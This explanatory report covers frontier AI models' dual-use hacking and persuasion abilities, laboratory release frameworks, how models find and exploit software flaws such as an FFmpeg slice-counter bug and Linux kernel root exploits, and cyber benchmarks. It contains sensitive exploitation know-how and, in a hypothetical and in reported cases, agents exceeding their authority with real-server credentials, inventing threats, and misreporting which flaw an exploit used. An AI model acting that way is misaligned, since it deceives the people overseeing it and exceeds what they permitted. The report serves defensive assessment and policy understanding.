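# Frontier AI in hacking and deception: what the models can do, how they are tested, and how laboratories decide on release

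## What dual use means, and the path from training to release

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Most are large language models. A developer trains them on huge amounts of text and computer code to predict how a text continues, then trains them further until they can hold a conversation, write software and operate other programs. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build these models, and people in the field call these companies laboratories.

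Two abilities make it hard to decide whether to release such a model. It may be able to find flaws in software and take advantage of them, and it may be able to write, speak and argue well enough to deceive people. Both abilities are dual use, meaning that the same skill serves legitimate and harmful ends. The US government uses the phrase for whole models as well as for single skills, as in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which presents draft voluntary advice from the federal standards institute. (A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks.)

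### One request, two senders

Suppose someone gives a model the code of a program that stores hospital appointments, and asks it to find a flaw that would let a stranger read other patients' records and to prove that the flaw is real. The request may come from someone who maintains the program. Automated checking tools raise many false alarms, and a working demonstration shows the maintainer which alarm matters and, later, whether the repair holds. But an intruder who has obtained the code could send the same request and use the same answer. The difference comes after the model has replied, when the maintainer repairs the program or the intruder reads the records.

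Persuasive writing has the same problem. Suppose an email that appears to come from the payroll office asks an employee to confirm their bank details by Friday. A company's security team could send it as an exercise, with a link to a page explaining which warning signs the employee missed, and a criminal could send the same email with a link to a page that collects passwords. Making the email more convincing would help both of them. The criminal's version is social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get into a system or to obtain money or secrets.

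Some requests make the sender's harmful intent clear. Nobody who maintains hospital software needs a program that locks every record and a note demanding payment. But many requests fall between that and an ordinary programming question. Their purpose isn't clear from the text, and the sender can always claim a good one. Refusing all of these requests would take a useful tool away from defenders, while granting them all would also help intruders.

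OpenAI, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), wrote that more capable models can strengthen defence but can also enable attacks at unprecedented speed and scale. Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saw "reason for optimism" because the skills that make a model dangerous in the wrong hands also help people find and fix flaws. Neither statement establishes whether attackers or defenders gain more, which depends largely on facts outside the model. A defender who finds a flaw first still has to repair it and get the repair onto every machine, while an intruder needs only one machine that the repair hasn't reached.

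### Terms from computer security

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid. In the appointment program, the server might check that a visitor has logged in but not whether the requested record is theirs, so changing a number in the web address brings up another patient's file. An exploit is the code or series of actions that uses a vulnerability to produce an effect. Here it could be a script of a few lines that requests every record number in turn.

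A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw, and it protects only the machines whose owners install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about, so no patch exists for it. Intruders value zero-days because even owners who install every update remain exposed.

Many flaws do little damage alone, because the systems most worth attacking are hardened targets, with several up-to-date layers of defence. A current web browser, for example, runs each page's code inside a sandbox, a compartment with very few permissions. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the code that draws the page still needs another flaw to get out of the sandbox.

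A language model only produces text. To do anything on a computer, it needs a harness (some documents call it a scaffold), the software that gives it tools, memory and a budget during a task or test. When the model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the result as text. A model working in this loop, reading each result before it chooses its next action, is an agent. A model that fails a task with poor tools may complete it with better ones, so a test score describes the model and harness together.

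### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what people believe or do by communicating with them, whether or not the message is true. A doctor may persuade a patient to accept a vaccine by showing them accurate infection figures. A false message can fail to persuade, as when a letter about a frozen account reaches someone who has never had an account at that bank.

Deception is getting someone to believe something the speaker thinks is false. This doesn't require saying anything false. A seller who truthfully says that a car has had one careful owner, but keeps quiet about the crash, is deceiving the buyer.

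Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about its boundary. Roughly, it means steering a person's choice by getting around their judgement, for example through fear, false urgency or emotional dependence. Manipulators often lie, but a caller who rings a frightened debtor every night to recite real debts is manipulating without lying. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, defines its category of "harmful manipulation" as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns aimed at public opinion. Emptying one pensioner's account by fraud might fit the definition, but it does not resemble the examples.

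These distinctions affect what an experiment can show. A researcher who counts how many people changed their minds after talking to a model has measured persuasion. To find out whether the model deceived them, the researcher also has to check what it told them or left out.

The word "deception" also covers two different situations. A person can use a model to deceive somebody else, or the model can mislead its own user or developer, for instance by reporting that it has finished a task it abandoned. OpenAI classifies a model's ability to deceive its overseers under loss of control, a separate category from manipulation.

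### Why a laboratory cannot simply leave these skills out

Hacking and deception mostly rely on skills that models also need for legitimate work, so a developer can't easily leave them out of training. A model learns programming from working programs, bug reports and the fixes that followed. It then practises on tasks whose results can be checked, such as writing code that must pass a test, and training reinforces whatever behaviour succeeded. Debugging and writing an exploit both involve guessing where a program goes wrong, trying an input, reading the output and guessing again.

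Anthropic says the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release generally, are "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". This is a developer's account of its own model, not a finding from a controlled experiment. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another model's outputs, raises a related concern. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warned that a model trained on many harmless outputs, from ordinary coding and defensive security work, may learn skills that also apply to attacks. If so, removing every openly offensive example from the training data would still leave much of the offensive skill.

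The same reasoning applies to persuasion. A good tutor works out what a student has misunderstood, picks an example the student will recognise and adjusts the tone when the student gets frustrated. A fraudster who messages a victim over several weeks uses the same skills. A developer probably cannot train a model to explain well in dialogue without also training much of what makes a message convincing.

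Developers can still limit a model's capabilities. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report series from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists this as one type of protective measure, alongside behavioural training, detection and intervention, and access control. Leaving material out of training should work best when the dangerous knowledge is narrow and few other tasks need it. Knowledge of software flaws is broad and many other tasks need it, so laboratories mostly leave the skill in the model and put controls around it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, states as a general principle that reducing risk usually does not require reducing capability.

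### Two routes to harm

Those controls have to do different things depending on where the harm comes from. OpenAI distinguishes "a malicious user", who uses the model to cause harm, from "a misaligned model", which causes harm autonomously. Misaligned here means that the model pursues aims or uses methods that its developer and user did not want.

The malicious user is the intruder or fraudster from the earlier examples. The problem lies in the user's request, which the model carries out as asked.

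A misaligned model may hack or deceive even when its user is honest. For example, an engineer might ask an agent to test the security of a copy of a company's server. If the agent gets stuck, it might find a password for the real server in a configuration file and log in there because that is the quickest way to finish. It would then have exceeded its authority, meaning that it went beyond what the people responsible had permitted. An agent negotiating a refund might likewise invent a lawsuit to frighten the clerk.

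A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use or harmful action less likely, and one that stops malicious users may do nothing about a model that causes harm on its own. Identity checks keep some criminals out, but the engineer in the example would pass them all. Denying the agent network access would have protected the real server, but it wouldn't stop a criminal who only wants text to paste into an email. OpenAI therefore lists different claims that a developer might try to establish for each risk. Against malicious users, the developer might show that they cannot get past the model's refusals, that monitoring catches them before they do unacceptable damage, or that only trustworthy people have access. Against a misaligned model, the developer might show that the model cannot carry out harmful actions alone, that it reliably follows instructions, that people and other AI systems watch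 what it does, or that it lacks the permissions to cause harm.

The timing also differs, because a malicious outsider normally has to wait until the model is available, or steal it, while a model can exceed its authority as soon as someone connects it to tools, which happens during training and testing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) linked the company's plans for stronger monitoring and containment to the risks of developing and testing models internally. By November 2026, OpenAI held that frontier training should run without live internet access, and was testing its barriers by having its strongest models try to break out of the training environment (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

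The routes can also overlap. A user who tells an agent to get a result "whatever it takes" makes a crime more likely, even without asking for one.

### The stages of a release

Most large developers have published some policy for handling these risks. The August 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, counted nine policies with capability thresholds and twelve with safeguards for deployment. OpenAI's framework, dated April 2025, is detailed enough to follow step by step. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, so the procedure below is an example and may differ from current practice in its details.

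**Training.** Risk management starts before the model is finished. OpenAI provides for assessing a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, if its forecasts suggest severe risk during development. In September 2026, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens successful behaviour. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that the same rigour is hard to achieve with AI.

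Capability tests then measure what the model can do. Testers try to approximate a determined adversary, so they use a version that almost never refuses, the most powerful settings and the best available harness. Drawing out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. Automated tests come first, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. Human experts or outside evaluators may then do slower work. OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, because someone may later build a better harness.

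**Comparison with a threshold.** A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance by a laboratory, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI applies these thresholds to cybersecurity, and its *Path to Astra* records the first Critical rating, for the model Astra. OpenAI has no such threshold for persuasion because it concluded that persuasion does not meet its criteria.

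Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group of company leaders from several departments reads a report on the tests and can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence. A low score can help rule out a capability, but a high score does not prove that the model could perform the task outside the test. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold only because it could not rule this out.

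**Choosing and testing safeguards.** For each way harm could happen, staff choose a safeguard, a method of measuring its effectiveness, and the level it must reach. Someone must then attack the safeguard, for example by writing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help it was trained to refuse.

Safeguard tests differ from capability tests, which remove the model's refusals to learn what it could do. A safeguard test leaves every protection on and measures how much a hostile user can still extract. A model can do alarmingly well on the capability tests and still be fit for release if its safeguards work.

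The advisory group weighs the model's capability, its safeguards and the remaining risk. It also considers what other developers have released, since restricting one model achieves less when a comparable one is freely available. It then makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and makes the final decision about a model it also wants to sell. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable evaluators are available.

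There are four broad outcomes:

- General release makes the model available to the public, usually with some requests blocked.
- Restricted release limits the model, or its most dangerous functions, to chosen users. With vetted access, users whose identity and purpose the laboratory has checked face fewer restrictions.
- Delay means that the laboratory still intends to release the model, but only after more work on safeguards or more testing.
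- Withholding means that it keeps the model from outside users with no plan to release it.

These options overlap. To outsiders, a delay with no release date looks much like withholding. A company may also use a model internally that it never releases to the public, so internal use needs its own decision. OpenAI now divides a model's progress into three stages, research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next.

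**Monitoring.** The assessment before release is partly a forecast, because users will try things that the testers did not. After release, OpenAI relies on automated detection, human review and investigations of suspicious accounts. It also records foreseeable changes that would undermine its original justification, which could include a new jailbreak or a much better harness. If the model still runs on computers the developer controls, the developer can respond by tightening a filter, closing accounts or withdrawing a feature. It has no such control over copies of an open-weight model already in circulation, since anyone can download and run the model's parameters. OpenAI lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a fresh assessment, even for a model already in use.

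## How a model finds and exploits a software flaw

Laboratories have explained their models' work most fully for memory errors. Operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++, which let a program read or write outside the block of memory it has reserved. Such an error often just crashes the program, but an attacker who can control what the program writes, and where, may be able to take it over.

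Before language models, programmers had two kinds of tool for catching these errors, and models now work alongside both. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. A sanitizer adds checks that stop the program and produce a report as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't. Neither tool takes account of what the program is for. A fuzzer can run for years without producing the unusual input that triggers an error, and a sanitizer detects an error only when some input triggers it.

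### From reading the code to a confirmed crash

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses a model to search for vulnerabilities. Anthropic puts a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection, starts a coding agent there and asks it, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file of fixed values gets a 1, while a file that handles raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate agents then take one file each, so that hundreds of them don't find the same bug. They start with the files that scored highest.

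OpenAI began in a similar way when it searched the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), agents picked out the security-relevant code that a user with few permissions can reach, which left about 7% of more than 40 million lines to read. A flaw that no attacker can reach is still a bug, but reporting it as a security problem mostly wastes the maintainer's time.

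The agent then reads the code and guesses where it might go wrong. One such guess led Mythos Preview to a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to decode video. In the common H.264 format, each video frame is divided into one or more slices, and each slice into small blocks of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it sometimes reads the neighbouring block, but only if both belong to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to. Before decoding, it fills the table with 65,535, the largest number an entry can hold, to mark every position as not yet assigned to a slice.

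The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit. If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one of them gets the number 65,535. FFmpeg may then match that number with the filler, treat a neighbour that doesn't exist as real, and write outside its memory.

The filler dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the surrounding code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Anthropic says automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Running it repeatedly helped little because ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, and a random change to a file is very unlikely to produce 65,536 of them. Someone who reads the code and notices that the table and the counter have different limits can work out the dangerous number directly.

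A guess like this still needs a test, because some earlier check might reject the strange input. The agent runs the real program, adds lines that print intermediate values or uses a debugger, and revises its guess. For FFmpeg, the test is a video file with one absurdly divided frame, and the guess is confirmed if the sanitizer reports a write outside the reserved memory. Carlini and colleagues say that, because of this check, they had not met a single false report in FFmpeg. They also say that all 112 bugs Anthropic had sent to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, proved genuine. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found those bugs. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports 22 security flaws and 90 other bugs, which add up to the same total.

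Sanitizers don't detect flaws in which a program breaks a rule without touching the wrong memory. The hospital program from the previous section doesn't crash when it returns another patient's file. Anyone reporting that flaw has to state the rule the program should follow and then show, perhaps with two test accounts, that the program breaks it. Mozilla found that some of the less serious bugs Opus 4.6 found overlapped with those fuzzers usually catch, but that the model had also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

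Even a real crash may not be evidence of a flaw if the test conditions are artificial. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla published a sample of its bug reports. One of the tests alters Firefox's colour picker to imitate a choice that normally only a person can make. A reviewer has to check that the alteration only stands in for a real user and doesn't itself create the flaw.

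### Severity, exploit and patch

Once a bug is confirmed, Anthropic gives the report to another copy of the model and asks whether the bug is "real and interesting", which filters out valid but trivial findings. People then check the most serious bugs. The FFmpeg flaw was not rated critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place in memory, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn it into a working exploit.

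An exploit for a hardened target usually has to use several flaws in sequence. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives an example from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. To make pages fast, V8 translates their code into machine instructions and leaves out safety checks that its analysis marks as unnecessary. OpenAI's security model GPT-5.6-Cyber found that V8 wrongly skipped a check in one case when converting a value to a whole number. The number could then be far larger than V8 allowed for, so V8 could also omit the check that keeps a page within its own memory. An attacker could then read or change other data, but only inside a compartment that V8 builds around its memory. The model found another flaw that let it escape this compartment. Taking over the computer would still have required a way out of Chrome's main sandbox.

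Older design decisions can block a model's attacks. Mozilla had changed Firefox so that attackers could no longer tamper with certain shared objects in its privileged part. Mozilla reports that when its engineers read the logs of their AI searches, they saw the models repeatedly try to escape the sandbox this way and fail.

Agents also misreport their successes. Help Net Security writes that in an early run of OpenAI's kernel search, agents claimed 200 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access, which is complete control of the machine. Human reviewers found that 20 of them used a different unknown flaw from the one assigned. These 20 exploits worked, but a maintainer who repaired the flaw named in the report would have left the one actually used open. OpenAI tightened the instructions and added an independent check that each exploit uses the assigned flaw.

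The last step is to write a patch. A patch for FFmpeg has to stop a real slice number from equalling the filler, for instance by rejecting frames with too many slices. The tester then runs the hostile video again, along with the project's ordinary tests, to check that the crash is gone and normal video still plays. FFmpeg's maintainers have since fixed the flaw. For the kernel, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, OpenAI gives the model the relevant source code and tells it to follow the conventions of the surrounding code and look for the same mistake elsewhere. OpenAI's researchers review every patch before sending it to the maintainers, who can still choose to use their own.

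### Earlier systems

Models have taken over these steps gradually. In 2023 Google began using them in fuzzing to write the small programs that feed inputs to one part of a larger program. By late 2024, according to SC Media's *Google’s AI-powered fuzzing tool discovers 26 new vulnerabilities*, this had exposed 26 flaws, including one that had been in the OpenSSL encryption library for about 20 years. The fuzzer still searched for the flaws. Google's Big Sleep project went further by having an agent imitate how a human researcher works. Meanwhile, DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help.

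In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan showed that a model could find a previously unknown flaw just by reading code. Heelan says in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he gave OpenAI's o3 model, with no tools, code from the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The model found that one connection could free a piece of memory while another was still using it. But Heelan had chosen the code, and he checked the result himself.

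Mozilla's early audits, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, produced too many false reports to be practical. Mozilla attributes the later improvement to better models and to its own progress in directing them and filtering their output.

### What maintainers have confirmed

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. The public could not check most of these findings at the time, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws and Anthropic would not describe the rest while they were open to attack.

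Carlini and colleagues report that contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed a sample of 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, and to within one level in 98%. If the same held for the remaining reports, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But the 198 may not resemble the rest, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some unpublished reports. When it releases one of these reports, anyone can confirm that the text hasn't changed since April, though the fingerprint can't show that the flaw is real.

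Anthropic reported that about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine over the network. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000.

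Firefox provides the best outside confirmation, since Mozilla's engineers examine each report and ship the fixes. Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, 14 of them of high severity. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says that Firefox 150 fixed another 271 vulnerabilities that an early version of Mythos Preview had identified. In November 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its Astra model trained for security work and open only to vetted customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and quotes the Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead confirming that the model had found new high-severity flaws even after several generations of AI-assisted repair. Mozilla had fixed more than 60 of the findings by the time of the announcement, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6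 Cyber*.

These Firefox figures don't form a trend, because they come from searches of different lengths and some count only high-severity flaws. The number of public advisories is no better as a measure. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explain that Mozilla used to group memory errors it had found internally under a single entry in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and now publishes a separate advisory for each. The count would therefore rise even if the browser had as many flaws as before.

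The V8 findings are only partly confirmed. Google fixed the skipped check in July 2026 and gave it a catalogue number, CVE-2026-15903. OpenAI also describes the companion flaw but gives no number for it. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported over 400 vulnerabilities in "a popular operating system kernel", three critical ones in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It did not name these products, so outsiders could not check the claims.

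OpenAI has published much more about its October search of the Linux kernel. Agents found 2,308 possible bugs in 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them over another 30. TechRadar says that errors in the model's analysis explained only 3% of the failures to reproduce a bug. Agents then turned the promising bugs into 1,169 working root exploits, which relied on 948 distinct flaws. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* adds that 588 of these flaws were previously unknown. The other 360, more than a third, were already known, although the exploits for them may have been new.

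API use cost $1,213,430, or about $1,280 for each distinct flaw. OpenAI compares this with hacking contests that have paid $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. The API cost leaves out the salaries of the people who built the system and spent days checking its output, and no contest would buy 948 exploits at those prices. Even against a specially hardened kernel, a much smaller run produced 21 such exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each, which is not far above the average for the ordinary kernel. All of these exploits require an account on the machine, so none of them alone lets a stranger in over the internet.

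The figure of 948 is OpenAI's own count. Its researchers reviewed the exploits, and outside specialists confirmed that some of the techniques were new to them, but that does not verify the total. After ten days, 61 of the flaws had patches in the main kernel and 43 more had patches waiting. The patches support the claim that these flaws were real, but OpenAI may not have prompted the 61 repairs, since TechRadar treats them as already made by the time OpenAI finished its analysis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* also notes that independent verification is limited.

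### Would a cheaper model have found them?

Some outside researchers doubt that results like these need the strongest models. One team says its agent, running on the publicly available GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, found more than 300 bugs in three days for under $20,000. The team also objects that Anthropic had described only a handful of complete exploits, while the talk of thousands of flaws suggested a larger achievement. That objection is fair. The team's total shows that cheaper models can find many bugs, but it is little evidence of whether they would find the same ones or of how serious the team's bugs were.

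Heelan ran a more direct comparison on a kernel flaw he already knew. Beebom's *OpenAI’s o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* reports that o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 3 of 100 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in none of 100.

Repeated runs narrow such gaps. If every run has an independent 8% chance of success, 25 runs find the flaw at least once about 88% of the time. With a 3% chance, 25 runs succeed about 53% of the time, and 100 runs about 95%. A patient user of a weaker model can therefore often catch up, provided the model has some chance of success and the user can tell right answers from wrong ones. For memory errors, a sanitizer makes that sorting easy. The test also started from a flaw and a piece of code that a person had already chosen, which spared the model much of the search.

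The laboratories base their reply mainly on exploitation results. Carlini and colleagues took flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and asked models to build exploits for a test version of the engine alone. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when they repeated the experiment. In another of their tests, across about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview caused roughly twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6 and took full control of ten programs, while Opus 4.6 took full control of none. OpenAI's kernel search also showed a large difference between models. Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier general model, reached 166 exploits with the same search tool that GPT-6 Cyber used to reach 948.

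In each case the developer of the winning model ran the comparison, and an outsider might get better results from the weaker model with a harness built around it. Still, the two sides are partly talking about different things. The evidence fits a modest advantage for the strongest models in noticing bugs and a large one in exploiting them. Even the weaker model produced 166 root exploits, which is concerning.

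### Why repairs fall behind

A laboratory can double its search by starting twice as many agents. Repairs are harder to speed up, because someone who knows the project has to understand each report, make sure the patch breaks nothing else and prepare a release. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on how few people do this work. In 94% of the widely used open-source projects they studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

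Bad AI-generated bug reports were the first burden on maintainers. Mozilla points out that asking a model to find a "problem" takes almost no effort, while answering a plausible but wrong report takes a maintainer's time. As models improved, good reports replaced some of the bad ones, and maintainers can't ignore those. According to a summary on daily.dev, the Linux kernel's security mailing list went from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day, and kernel maintainers saw AI-generated noise give way to legitimate reports. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the old volume.

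OpenAI's programme to help open-source projects produced hundreds of issues in its first five days, and dozens of merged patches. Human review also delays findings before they reach maintainers. Anthropic checks its serious reports by hand to avoid flooding projects, and says the length of this process is one reason so few of its early findings had patches.

Some maintainers, however, describe progress on the backlog. Mozilla put other work aside, fixed its 271 flaws in time for one release, and said it had "turned the corner". ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, wrote in November 2026 that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, and added "that sounds lovely if true". The article also cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures had more than doubled since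 the start of the year. Disclosures include flaws with patches, so the increase doesn't measure the backlog. The encouraging accounts come from two of the best-supported projects in open source, and a library with two volunteers may be doing much worse.

A patch also creates a risk, because anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. This is easier than discovering a flaw from scratch, since the patch shows where to look. Antipov (2026), in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*, reports that Mozilla had seen signs that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, could use published Firefox patches to attack older versions. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private until most users have updated, but it can't hide the code change. Since September 2026 it has released Firefox updates more often, which gets fixes to users sooner.

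## Benchmarks for finding flaws and writing exploits

Testers rank models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Searches like those of Firefox and the Linux kernel differ too much in length, cost and target to allow a ranking. Cyber benchmarks vary mainly in how much of an attacker's work the organisers have already done. The easiest only require the model to know a fact, while the hardest require it to break into a product in current use, and nobody can say in advance whether that is possible.

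### Questions and puzzles

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest test to run. The model might see ten lines of C and four descriptions of what is wrong with the code, and a program checks its choice against the answer key. The result is weak evidence of hacking ability, because a model can recognise a memory error without being able to exploit it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes no cyber test of this kind.

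Capture-the-flag puzzles come from hacking contests and require the model to act. The organiser hides a secret string, the flag, behind a deliberate weakness. The model gets a command line, a description of the puzzle, and some files or a server address. It succeeds if it submits the flag, which a program can check instantly. Cybench, released in 2024, contains 40 such puzzles. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) object in *ExploitGym* that benchmarks of this type mostly use artificial flaws in small programs. The solver also knows that a solution exists, unlike someone searching a real product for flaws.

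Cybench was informative for less than two years. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every Cybench puzzle it was given, on every attempt. Testers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. OpenAI's internal puzzles also became saturated. The security firm Penligent relays a score of 96.7% on them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before assessing Astra, OpenAI retired both these puzzles and CVE-Bench, a collection of 40 tasks on web applications.

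### Reproducing a known flaw

CyberGym tests models on 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives a description of a flaw and the project's code from before the repair, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The grader runs the program on that input and checks for a crash. Because the model is given the description, the benchmark tests the confirmation step from the previous section but not the search for flaws.

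In June 2026 the best models had similar scores on this test. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The gap between the two GPT models was wider on ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit: GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, similarly found that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were nearly saturated, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits.

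A crash also doesn't prove that the model triggered the intended flaw. To check this, SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in two browsers' JavaScript engines, also runs the model's input on repaired versions. OpenAI found that the public grader still often couldn't trace a crash to the right source files, and added an AI agent to investigate the cause.

### From a trigger to an exploit

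ExploitGym contains 898 real flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but normally not the patch. It must then run code on a separate target with privileges it shouldn't have. The target holds a flag that only such code can read, and the flag is newly generated so that the agent can't know it from training.

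Wang and colleagues describe how GPT-5.4 solved one V8 task. The input that triggered the bug was a five-line program that failed an internal check in V8's debugging version but produced only a harmless error in the normal version. GPT-5.4 found that the bug depended on the type of object V8 was handling. It built an object that V8 treated as a string, which made V8 read memory it shouldn't. The model then found a way to read any of the process's memory, and finally made V8 start the program that prints the flag.

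A run scores only if the agent captures the flag by exploiting the assigned flaw, which another AI agent judges from the record of the run. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags but scored only 120, because it got in another way in the other 90 cases. Mythos Preview captured 226 and scored 157. The rejected runs are also evidence of skill. In a few, the agent decided that the assigned flaw was useless and searched the code for a new one.

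Two of the paper's authors checked the judges by labelling 58 runs by hand. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched theirs every time. Claude Opus 4.6's differed twice, both times because it had accepted an exploit for an unrelated flaw. Anthropic helped to carry out Mythos Preview's runs, in which the model had an extra file of instructions, and only the Claude judge graded them. At that judge's measured error rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be false, far too few to explain its lead of 37.

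These runs had standard defences switched off, including the one that shuffles memory addresses so that an attacker can't predict them. Wang and colleagues then reran the solved tasks with the defences on. Mythos Preview still succeeded on 45 of the 157 tasks it had solved, and GPT-5.5 on 21 of its 120. GPT-5.4's V8 exploit stopped working.

Each task had a two-hour limit. When the limit was raised to six hours, Mythos Preview kept solving new tasks after the second hour, while Opus 4.6 solved about 15 tasks in the first 30 minutes and then stalled. ExploitGym therefore still separates strong models, but nobody knows the highest possible score, because some of the flaws may not be exploitable. All the runs in the paper together solved only 239 tasks.

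### Why the older model has the higher ExploitGym score

ExploitGym changed between June and November, which explains why GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June is higher than the 32.1% published in November for its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on the test than both GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The May scores in the table come from Wang and colleagues, the June scores from Neowin and Penligent, and the September scores from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

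| Model | Published in 2026 | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | May | 13.4% | 898 tasks, two hours each |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May | 17.5% | 898 tasks, two hours each |
| GPT-5.5 | June | 25.95% | probably 898 tasks |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June | 39.5% | probably 898 tasks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | 33.7% | a "longer run configuration" |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September | 30.3% | 869 tasks, offline, no time limit |
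| GPT-6 Astra | September | 42.4% | 869 tasks, offline, no time limit |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | November | 32.1% | probably the later version |

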